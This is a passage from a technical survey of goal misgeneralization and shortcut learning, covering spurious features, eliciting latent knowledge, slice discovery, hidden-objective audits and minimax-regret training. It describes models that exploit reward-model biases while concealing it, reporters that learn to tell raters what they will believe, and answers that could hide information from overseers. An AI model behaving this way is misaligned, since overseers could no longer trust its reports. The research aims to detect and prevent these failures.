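A proxy that never varied in training is a bigger problem. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies data with known environments and measures how much a spurious feature's typical value differs between them, given the stable features. If the difference is undetectable, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable features. In one version of the model, the number of examples needed falls with the square of the difference, so doubling the difference cuts that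 number to a quarter. But a large difference in one shortcut may not help identify another. For example, photographs from different countries might expose a background cue while a watermark stays equally predictive everywhere.

Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data do identify the stable feature, but only an exhaustive search is known to find it. They show that any fast algorithm for these cases would also solve a problem they assume is hard. This worst-case result rests on an unproven assumption, so it is weak evidence about typical data sets.

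Dividing the training records by date would not have helped with Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant, which learned before the pandemic to book restaurants, because none of those records came from a period when people avoided meeting. Someone would have had to create such examples, and Alavi takes the theorem as a reason to create them by editing existing data. For example, someone who knows the right label for a digit after it is recoloured can tell whether the label depends on colour.

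### Whether pretrained knowledge can break the tie

During pretraining, large language models learn a lot about what people usually mean. Developers could ask a model to use this knowledge to identify proxies, or rely on the knowledge to make the intended goal easier to learn.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) told GPT-4 that a mouse should find the cheese in a maze, showed it sample runs, and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the training levels did not distinguish the cheese from its location. Researchers had already published this failure, so GPT-4 may have seen descriptions of it in training, but the result still suggests that a language model can name a proxy that developers have not named themselves.

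Naming the proxy was not enough to change what the agent learned. Nait El Barj and Sautory had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs in new mazes, used its preferences to train a new reward, and then continued training the agent on the original levels with that reward. Generalization improved in seven of the ten settings where the cheese could vary within a region. It did not improve when the cheese was always in the corner, because a penalty for going to the corner without cheese never applied.

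*Midtraining*, in which developers train a pretrained model on further documents before fine-tuning it, provides more direct evidence about the trained system's own assumptions. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models documents about different values and then fine-tuned both identically. In a toy example, the fine-tuning data expressed preferences among cheeses. A model whose documents explained these preferences by affordability generalized towards affordable things, while one whose documents explained them by pro-American values generalized towards those values. The fine-tuning data fit both explanations, so the earlier training determined how each model generalized.

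In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models that assigned crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. Both motives led to the same choice in the 8,192 fine-tuning examples. A model first trained on 190 million tokens of text about the charter followed it in 90% of test cases where the motives conflicted. A model first trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92% of those cases.

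Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other model fell from 92% to 46%. In ordinary conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so questioning it would not have revealed the change.

Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but not in fine-tuning. Even when fine-tuning consistently favoured the charter, the largest model followed these two clauses only 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. The documents had much less effect when reinforcement learning replaced ordinary fine-tuning. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

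Baines and colleagues mostly used one training run per condition, in a simple invented setting, and they expect that frontier developers have better methods. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after reasoning training. Pretrained knowledge seems to bias a model towards the intended goal, but only weakly if a small amount of evidence can reverse that bias. Sensitivity to a small amount of evidence helped in CoinRun, but it does harm when the few examples that distinguish the goal from the proxy favour the proxy, as they can when people make mistakes in grading a system's work.

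### When raters supply every label

Suppose people rate an assistant's answers and training rewards the ones they approve. The assistant could learn to give true answers or answers the rater will believe. Researchers named the goal of pleasing the rater years ago, but being able to name it isn't enough to train against it when approval is the only label.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted video. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but the video would still look normal. The developers therefore train another part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it only on situations simple enough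 for people to be confident of the answer.

A *direct translator* is a reporter that answers from what the system has worked out about the vault. A *human simulator* instead works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Let $t_i$ be the true answer to training question $i$, $h_i$ the answer a rater would give, and $y_i$ the label. If raters supply every label, then $y_i=h_i$. If they are also right every time, then $t_i=h_i$, and for any weights $w_i$,

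$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(t_i,y_i)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell(h_i,y_i)$$

Both reporters have the same loss, and no reweighting of the training data can separate them. With the archive watermark, a designer could give more weight to the pictures in which the watermark did not match the bird, but here the two reporters give the same answer on every training example.

Rater errors would distinguish the two reporters, but they would favor the human simulator. Suppose raters get 20 of 1,000 answers wrong. The human simulator matches every label, while the direct translator matches 980. If JTT started from a truthful first model, it would treat exactly those 20 rater errors as the model's mistakes. If it then included each of them 49 times, they would make up 980 of the 1,960 training examples. Truthful answers would match only half of the labels, so JTT would train the system to reproduce the raters' errors instead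 of removing the shortcut.

### Trying to separate truth from approval

The obvious solution is to get labels from someone who knows more than the rater. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software weaknesses and an observer checks for only three of the others, a reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer and lose reward.

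But a reporter could imitate a more careful observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter would do as well as the direct translator in training and fail only when the system exploited something that no person understands. AI assistants could extend what people understand, but training them to explain everything the system has learned might take far more resources than training the system itself. People could also adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos, but that model might contain no recognisable concept of a diamond.

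Christiano and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, better data is not enough and training also needs some bias towards the direct translator. They deliberately reject any strategy if they can describe one plausible way it could fail. They don't claim that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and they find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would simply translate what the system already knows.

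Several replies propose a suitable bias, such as rewarding reporters for more varied answers, since a human simulator would describe a real diamond and a convincing fake in the same way. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, points out that a human simulator could vary its answers by choosing at random among the possibilities consistent with the video.

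*ELK contest submission route understanding through the human* proposes making the system predict the video from the reporter's answers alone. A human simulator would leave out facts that people can't see, so the predictions would get worse. Honesty would therefore measurably improve the predictions, but the reporter might also improve them by hiding information in the wording of misleading answers.

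A contributor to the online discussion *Article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al* questions whether training finds the highest-scoring strategy. The contributor argues that rewards strengthen particular computations in a network, so imperfect grading doesn't imply that the network will learn to exploit the grader. This is a fair objection to treating the human simulator as inevitable, but it doesn't show that the network will learn to be truthful, and developers would still need to know which computations the rewards strengthen.

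Developers might also bypass the trained answers by reading the model's internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes training a *probe*, a small classifier, to find patterns in that activity that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. If raters label all the probe's training examples, it is subject to the same ambiguity as the reporter. It could still succeed if the model represents truth more simply than it represents human opinion, but that is also an assumption about how networks learn.

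A proxy that nobody has named therefore needs a different remedy from one that nobody can separate from the goal. In the watermark case, the designer lacked a description of the proxy, but the training data already contained the exceptions. Approval is already a known proxy, and what developers lack is labels that don't depend on the rater's impression. They can sometimes get such labels by running an assistant's code against hidden tests, waiting to see whether a forecast comes true, or planting an error in a document and asking the assistant to find it. These methods create examples in which truth and approval can differ, which reweighting can then use. They don't work for questions whose answers nobody can check, and such questions may become more common as systems take on work that people can't follow.

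## Automated search for failures and their causes

Developers don't have to name a proxy in advance if a program can find it in a trained model. JTT and EIIL do part of this by rebalancing the data around a model's mistakes, but they don't describe what the mistakes have in common. With that description, a developer can check whether the problem is real, collect better data or write an edit.

A *failure slice* is a coherent subset of inputs on which a model does much worse than average. For example, some networks trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Patients with a collapsed lung and no drain are a failure slice, and missing the diagnosis could kill them. If the records don't mention drains, a hospital cannot simply look up the model's accuracy for these patients. *Slice discovery* is the automated search for failure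 slices.

### How Domino finds a slice

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) splits the search into three steps. The first is to embed each example, or turn it into a list of numbers. Domino uses a network trained on pictures and captions together, so a photo of a gull on a lake gets numbers close to those for the phrase "a bird on a lake".

The second step clusters the examples. Each cluster $j$ has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of predictions. An example with embedding $z$, label $y$ and prediction $\hat y$ fits the cluster to the degree

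$$P(j)\,P(z\mid j)\,P(y\mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y\mid j)^{\gamma}$$

The algorithm adjusts the clusters until they fit the held-out data as well as possible. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to whether examples share the same kind of error, relative to whether they look alike. In the bird pictures, one cluster might contain forest scenes labeled "waterbird" that the model classified as "landbird".

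The third step describes the cluster in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the class average, and picks the closest phrase from a list of thousands. For waterbirds on land, the subtraction removes most of what waterbirds have in common and should leave something close to "forest".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a model that did worse on a known slice of the data. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. When the cause was a shortcut in ordinary photographs, Domino's first choice of phrase to describe the slice was right 41% of the time, and its top ten included the right phrase 55% of the time.

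For shortcuts, a much cruder method that only sorted examples by correct label and prediction did better than Domino's clustering. This is probably because a strong shortcut causes most of the mistakes of a given type, so those mistakes already form the slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers a false sense of security about slices the tools miss.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

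Someone still has to interpret the clusters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students clusters of photographs from a network that detects objects such as trains and broccoli, and in which nobody had planted any failures. For each cluster, the students described where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then collected new photographs that fit each description and counted it as correct if accuracy on them was at least 20 points below average.

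| Source of the photographs shown | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. The researchers couldn't find at least 15 matching photographs for 44 of the 180 hypotheses, so the percentages leave those out. Hypotheses about rare situations are therefore the hardest to check.

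A cluster that looked coherent was no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fit a student's description, the hypothesis was right 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the clusters from the two methods. This is probably because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a network misses broccoli in 30% of photographs of every kind, and 200 of them show broccoli on pizza. An algorithm can then group 20 missed photographs that all show pizza, even though pizza doesn't make the network more likely to miss broccoli.

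Three students saw each cluster, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the clusters produced by the two methods. Acting on a wrong explanation wastes effort, and correcting for one cue can make a model worse on other groups, as results on UrbanCars showed.

### Newer ways to describe a failure

Recent methods try to connect the description more closely to what the model does. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses networks that first predict a list of concepts, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then predict the label from those concepts alone. It finds the concepts that most affect the network's mistakes, clusters the mistakes by the network's scores for those concepts, and reports which concepts define each cluster.

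On Waterbirds, about 80% of the ten most typical pictures in the matching clusters came from the known failure slices, compared with 62–72% for Domino on the same networks. The method also found an unplanned problem, in which the network misclassified some landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly judging them to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. The water background alone did not explain these mistakes, because the network correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water.

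Someone had to include size among the 112 bird attributes that the network learned, though nobody had to suspect it in advance. Konforti and colleagues say that the method needs a complete set of concepts, including ones that can describe the failure. If that set had no concept for an archive watermark, the watermark could not appear in an explanation. DISC, an earlier method that Ye and colleagues describe, has the same limit because it searches a predefined set of concepts for unstable ones.

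A language model can propose hypotheses without a fixed list. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model suggests relations between objects that might cause errors, a vision-language model finds examples of them, and a statistical test checks whether the model being tested makes more errors on those examples. This deals with the pizza problem, as long as the examples include the tested model's successes as well as its failures.

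Another option is to ask a person about a few cases. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied mistakes in detecting toxic comments. Their program picks out mistakes that may belong to the same slice (a group of mistakes that share a pattern) and asks an annotator to confirm. On several slices, it reached competitive accuracy with only 2–10% of the available slice labels. Recognising a pattern in examples is easier than predicting it, but people had defined the slices in this test beforehand.

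### From a suspicion to a test

Slice discovery finds features that go along with failure, and these may not be the cause. Alavi's PEEL procedure tests for a cause by editing the suspected feature and measuring how the model's output changes. The basic version starts from a list of possible edits. The mistake-driven version builds its own list, in these steps:

1. Collect held-out pictures that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, and training pictures that it gets right with the most confidence.
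2. Caption both sets, find concepts that are more common in one than in the other, and have a language model turn them into hypotheses.
3. Remove the suspected feature from confident pictures and add it to troublesome ones.
4. Measure the change in the margin, which is the correct class's lead in the model's scores, and compare it with the change from harmless edits.
5. Check a sample of the edits to make sure they did not alter the thing the model is supposed to recognise.
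6. Retrain with the confirmed edits and start again, until no new feature passes.

On Waterbirds, 93% of the landbird pictures the model had trouble with had water in the background, while almost none of those it classified confidently did. In one run, changing the background of the confidently classified landbird pictures lowered the margin by 9.9, while blurring the pictures lowered it by 3.0. After retraining, changing the background changed the margin by only about 1.

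The first step can also work without labels. Alavi tried collecting pictures on which the model had low confidence or disagreed with a second model trained from a different random start. In all nine runs where he compared the two approaches using exact edits, both confirmed the same kinds of edit.

The test also produced false alarms. The confident pictures have unusually high margins, so almost any large edit lowers those margins. Alavi tried placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another, and 10 of 30 passed the test as if they had revealed a shortcut. When he required real edits to beat a placebo as well, no placebo passed and every first-round finding still passed. He added this requirement after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

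### How well the search repairs a model

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The CelebA task here is to predict hair colour, and the shortcut is gender. Spawrious contains pictures of dogs, and the shortcut is location. For the exact-edits column, a language model matched each hypothesis to one of three operations built into the benchmarks: changing the background, toggling a watermark or swapping the second object. For the next column, image-generation software made whatever edit each hypothesis required.

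| Data set | Ordinary training | Search with exact edits | Search with generated edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with a watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | not available | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, easier version | 55.1% | not available | 73.2% | 80.1% |
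| Spawrious, harder version | 34.1% | not available | 46.5% | 44.1% |

With exact edits, the search beat every method that used group labels, and on UrbanCars it closed the gaps for both cues at once. But someone who already knew the shortcuts wrote the three operations it chose from. Choosing "toggle a watermark" from a list is much easier than thinking of watermarks in the first place, so the column for generated edits is the better test of whether the search can handle a proxy that no one has named.

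Generated edits still helped on five of the six data sets. The three runs on UrbanCars ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%, all far above ordinary training. The main weakness was making the edits rather than forming the hypotheses. In the bird and car data, only 14–43% of the accepted test edits actually changed the type of background. In a pilot, none of the three image editors added or removed a watermark more than 9% of the time.

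On CelebA, the search correctly identified gender as a possible shortcut but couldn't use this finding. In one run, the hypothesis "feature a man" passed the test, but the audit rejected it because 11 of 33 edits seemed to have changed the hair colour or the person. That run kept only edits about beards and sports stadiums. The other two runs kept no edits, so they returned the ordinary model.

The held-out data for the harder version of Spawrious was a problem because the pictures came from the same locations as the training pictures, and the model made at most five mistakes per class. The search kept four hypotheses, and accuracy improved even though none of them named a location. Two described the background in other terms, such as "lush, tropical background", and two were about whether the dog was running or standing.

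Search is also unnecessary when the list of possible edits is short. In a sentence-comparison task with 12 kinds of rewriting, Alavi trained on all 12 and got 64.7% on a test designed to expose shortcuts. Letting the mistake-driven search choose among the 12 gave 62.8%, and ordinary training gave 59.0%.

### When an edit changes the wrong thing

Suppose the software is meant to replace the background behind a waterbird but also turns the bird into a landbird. If the checker accepts this picture, the picture enters the training data with the label "waterbird". Alavi calls this a false accept.

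A few false accepts do limited harm when the training data already contain exceptions to every cue. Take the logistic model from the coverage analysis, with a core feature that is right 90% of the time and one remaining shortcut that is right 80% of the time. If a share $\delta$ of the edits reverses the core feature, it now appears to be right with probability

$$0.9(1-\delta)+0.1\,\delta=0.9-0.8\,\delta$$

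The core feature outweighs the shortcut as long as this is above 0.8, so the model can tolerate up to 12.5% bad edits. If the edits also covered the shortcut, the core feature would only have to beat chance, and the limit would be 50%.

A single false accept can ruin training if the data have no such exceptions. Suppose the edits randomise the background, but nobody has noticed a watermark that matches the label in every training picture. Let $c$, $s$ and $k$ be the support that the bird, the watermark and the background give to the label. The false accept shows the wrong bird, so its margin is $-c+s+k$. A genuine edit with the opposite background has a margin of $c+s-k$. The average of the two is

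$$\tfrac12\big[(-c+s+k)+(c+s-k)\big]=s$$

The smaller of these margins can't be more than $s$. As in the coverage analysis, training on data like these approaches the widest-margin classifier. For a given overall size of the weights, that classifier maximizes $s$ by putting all its weight on the watermark and none on the bird. It fits every training picture, including the bad one, but fails whenever the watermark is misleading.

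In Alavi's simulation, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. The result is fragile, because one genuine picture with a misleading watermark would make the model rely on the bird to some extent again. A penalty on large weights also helps counter this failure.

Deep networks did not collapse after a single bad edit, but they were still sensitive to bad edits. In the experiment with real bird photographs, 5% bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was covered. Accuracy was less sensitive when both the background and the watermark were covered, falling from 98.2% to 85.9% at 10% bad edits.

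PEEL's audit checks 50 edits of each kind. Even if all 50 are good, the true share of bad edits could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is more than enough to cause the 30-point drop above. Getting that limit below 1% would require checking about 300 edits and finding no bad ones.

The checker also has to identify the core feature correctly. On CelebA, a language model was supposed to discard hypotheses about the feature the classifier should recognise, but it classed blonde hair as context. Editing hair colour while keeping the label would have destroyed that feature. Alavi also tried a network that learned to generate its own edits. It painted over the objects, and an automatic checker accepted 79–92% of those edits. With a perfect checker, the network found almost nothing.

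### Shortcuts that cover for each other

Testing an edit by counting how often it changes the model's answer can miss redundant shortcuts. Suppose a classifier gives the core feature a weight of 1 and two shortcuts a weight of 0.8 each. When all three agree, the margin is 2.6. Reversing either shortcut lowers it to 1.0, so the answer stays the same and neither shortcut seems to matter. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, and the classifier gets the answer wrong.

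Alavi saw this happen in a network with eight shortcuts. A test that counted changed answers found none of them in three out of five runs. Measuring the margin found all eight in every run, and retraining then gave 71.2% worst-group accuracy, about as high as covering all eight from the start did. An auditor who sees only a system's final answers can't measure the margin, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical because even eight shortcuts have 28 pairs and 56 triples.

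### Hidden objectives in language models

Searching for a goal in a language model is harder, because the model's output is open-ended text and may include denials that it has the goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They gave it made-up documents describing these supposed biases, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases and not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases that it had encountered only in the documents.

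Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams could inspect the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not identify it. This is encouraging for developers, who have full access to their own models, but the training data contained documents describing the biases. There would probably be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident.

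Automated auditors have been less successful. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI investigator identified the same objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the results of many attempts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Their investigator did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that looked good in isolation did not help it. Models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples.

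Success rates on models with a planted goal don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a goal in a model that has none. Alavi's placebo edits suggest that such false positives could be a serious problem, and auditors could measure how often they occur by including ordinary models, with no planted goal, in the tests. Planted goals may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers have to describe a goal before they can plant it, so these exercises can't include a goal that nobody could describe.

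### What a search needs

A search can succeed only under four conditions:

- There is some input, found or made, on which the proxy leads to different behaviour from the intended goal.
- The search can express the right hypothesis.
- Someone or something can reliably tell a failure from a success.
- There are enough tests to reach the failure.

If a watermark matches the bird in every picture, including the held-out ones, relying on it causes no mistakes, so slice discovery has nothing to cluster. PEEL's comparison of confident and troublesome pictures would probably miss it too, because the watermark would be just as common in both. But if someone suspects that the model relies on the watermark, one good edit can expose this, just as moving the coin exposed the agent's goal in CoinRun. Editing therefore removes the need for unedited pictures in which the watermark and bird don't match, but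 the hypothesis still has to come from elsewhere. GPT-4's warning about the cheese suggests that language models can sometimes supply it.

Methods that rely on captions or lists of concepts can't find a proxy that people can't put into words. Others, such as ShortcutProbe, search for shortcuts directly in a network's internal features. In Alavi's tests, ShortcutProbe reached 82.4% on CelebA, where the mistake-driven search had failed. So a developer might remove a cue that nobody can describe, such as the one that reveals a patient's race in an X-ray, as long as doctors can still judge whether the diagnosis is right.

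Automated search for failures is harder without a reliable judge. When raters make every judgement, more computing power helps the search find answers they dislike, but not answers that fool them.

Rare failures are hard to find even with a perfect judge. If an agent pursues the wrong goal in one in 10,000 situations, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. A search that concentrates on suspicious cases can do much better, but only if its criteria for suspicion are roughly right.

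Search has recovered shortcuts from models' mistakes and hidden objectives from trained models, so it can sometimes supply the missing specification. Premise 4 holds only because of the word "reliably". Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a model has a serious failure slice, and uses a search that would find it 36% of the time, as Domino did, with no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 39%. A search that succeeded 90% of the time would lower it to 9%, but nobody has shown such a success rate for goals that arose by accident.

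## Training against the worst case without a list of proxies

The usual remedies need a description of the proxy, so a developer who searches for proxies and finds none has nothing to correct. Training could do without the description if it kept returning to the situations the system handles worst. Group DRO does this with groups that a person has labelled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do it with whole game levels, without anyone having to name the goal the agent might learn by mistake.

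Their method relies on *regret*, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets there. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. For a level $m$ and a policy $\pi$, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions, the regret is

$$G(\pi,m)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',m)-V(\pi,m)$$

where $V$ is the expected return under the intended goal.

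### Why ordinary training tolerates a proxy goal

Regret also allows a precise definition of a distinguishing situation. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing by $C$ if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has regret of more than $C$ on the intended goal. The definition requires only one such policy because an agent heading for the corner of a maze may still find the cheese by luck.

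If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that fails only in those levels loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training may not correct the failure.

The first theorem generalizes this example. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall allowed there, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy in every level. Its loss after deployment is more than $\beta C$, where $\beta$ is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment. With $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training loses more than 0.45 after deployment.

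The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy. Whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn, as one of the maze experiments illustrates. A mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, and its view of the maze included six copies of the dish's position but only one of the cheese's. When the researchers cut the six copies to one, even ordinary training worked fairly well with only a small share of distinguishing levels.

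### An adversary that chooses the levels

*Minimax regret* replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{m}G(\pi,m)$$

During training, an adversary (a second algorithm) searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent then trains on them. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise the agent's regret by choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner. Those levels soon make up much more than 1% of training, so the agent loses much more reward by ignoring the cheese.

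According to the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. Because the policy can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and its average regret can't exceed its largest. If the policy can't see everything that matters about a level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

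The guarantee is strong partly because its condition is demanding. No current method is certain to come within 0.01 of the best result in every level, which is much harder than doing so on average.

Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret would not work. Some mazes are impossible because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agent can learn nothing from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimised return, such mazes made up around 80% of its levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. In an impossible maze the regret is zero, since even the best policy gets nothing.

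### Tests in three maze games

Besides the game with the dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built one in which the cheese is usually in the top-left corner and one with keys and chests. In the last game, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

They compared two adversaries, each of which stores 4,096 high-regret levels. One, based on prioritized level replay, can only reuse levels drawn from the training mixture. The other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall.

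Both versions use the best possible return in each level. The practical version estimates it as the highest return the agent has achieved there. The exact version calculates it by solving the level, which in the game with keys and chests means checking 21,600 orders of collection. Nobody could do this for a realistic task, so the exact version shows how well the method might work with a better estimate.

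In the corner game, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1% and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded with every positive share of distinguishing levels in all three games, including one level in 100,000.

Training for longer did not always make up the difference. In the dish game, with distinguishing levels at 0.1%, ordinary training slowly recovered after 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as much computing time per step, but ordinary training ran for more than seven times as many steps.

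Estimated regret failed badly with the keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, an agent that wastes time on spare keys is unlikely to find a much better route by chance. Its highest return so far is close to its usual return, so the estimated regret is near zero even though the true regret is large. The adversary therefore had no signal to keep those levels. This failure matters especially for unforeseen goals, because an agent that has never done the right thing provides no evidence of how much better it could do.

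In a single maze with 122 possible cheese positions, some agents did well for most positions but failed for a few, and their average performance would not reveal which ones.

When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to amplify. The standard version of ACCEL could move walls and the mouse's starting point, but it could not move the cheese out of the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL succeeded even without distinguishing levels in the original mixture.

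### Whether defining the space names the proxy

Minimax regret doesn't require knowing the proxy, but the space of situations must include some where the proxy fails, and the reward must be correct in them. Someone has to decide that the cheese can be outside the corner, which looks like an indirect way of naming the corner as the proxy.

Deciding what can vary takes less foresight than deciding what the system might wrongly learn, and it can cover many proxies at once. A designer can make the cheese's position adjustable for variety, without suspecting that the mouse will learn to go to the corner. Changing the position also makes other proxies fail, such as stopping at a particular wall.

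The space of training examples is still a kind of list, however. Suppose a program generates bird pictures with adjustable species, backgrounds and weather, but always puts the archive watermark on waterbirds and never on landbirds. A classifier that relies only on the watermark makes no mistakes on any picture the program can produce, so its regret is zero throughout the space. The theorem's guarantee of good performance holds there, but it doesn't cover waterbirds without the mark.

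The space may not need to include every situation the agent later meets. In another test, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, ordinary training did poorly regardless of the region's size, but the regret-based methods sometimes succeeded. The theorem doesn't guarantee this success, which depends on how the agent happens to generalize.

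A designer could instead use a very broad simulator, perhaps one that learns from recordings of the world, and let the adversary explore it. More capable AI would also be a better adversary, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, so the method could improve along with the systems it trains. But a broad space makes the second requirement harder to meet. A program can check whether a mouse has reached the cheese in any maze, but a reward for good advice may be wrong in the strange situations an adversary would find.

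If the reward is human approval, minimax regret trains for the wrong goal. As with JTT, training would concentrate on cases where raters are mistaken and teach a truthful assistant to repeat their mistakes.

A language model could supply both the variations and the reward, though less reliably than a program that knows the rules. GPT-4 suggested moving the cheese, and Nait El Barj and Sautory then trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of runs. When the reward model clearly preferred one run, GPT-4 had the same preference 95–97% of the time, but the reward model missed nearly half of GPT-4's clear preferences. GPT-4 also favoured whichever run came second (56% to 43%), so the researchers asked it about each pair in both orders. An adversary that relied on such a reward could exploit the reward's errors.

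### Keeping more than one hypothesis

Minimax regret needs a reward in situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. Other methods need only unlabeled examples of those situations and a little human help afterwards. They train several models that all fit the training data but disagree on the unlabeled examples, and a person then chooses between the models.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call their version DivDis. Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. DivDis trains one network with two final layers, or *heads*. Both heads have to label the training pictures correctly. On the unlabelled pictures, training also minimises the mutual information between their answers:

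$$I(\hat y_1;\hat y_2)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of pictures on which the first head answers $a$ and the second answers $b$. The sum is zero if knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. When both answers are equally common, the sum is 1 if the heads always agree or always disagree. Lee and colleagues want independence rather than constant disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer could be using the same feature.

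In DivDis, a person labels the pictures on which the heads disagree most, usually 16. If one head has learned the bird and the other the background, a single labelled picture of a waterbird on land shows which head to keep.

Lee and colleagues removed every exception from the Waterbirds training data, then gave DivDis unlabelled pictures that did contain exceptions. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8% for two independently trained models. With four labels, it outperformed two other methods that used 128.

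DivDis had mixed results on the standard data sets, where the training pictures include exceptions. With settings chosen by average accuracy, it scored 81.0% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on hair colour, well ahead of JTT on both. But when settings were chosen with group labels, DivDis did no better on hair colour and trailed JTT there by 26 points.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to an agent's goal. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right, then let it explore, without reward, 50 levels where the coin was elsewhere. An algorithm called ACE compared images from the two sets of levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one high-scoring image for each. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen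 reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.7% |

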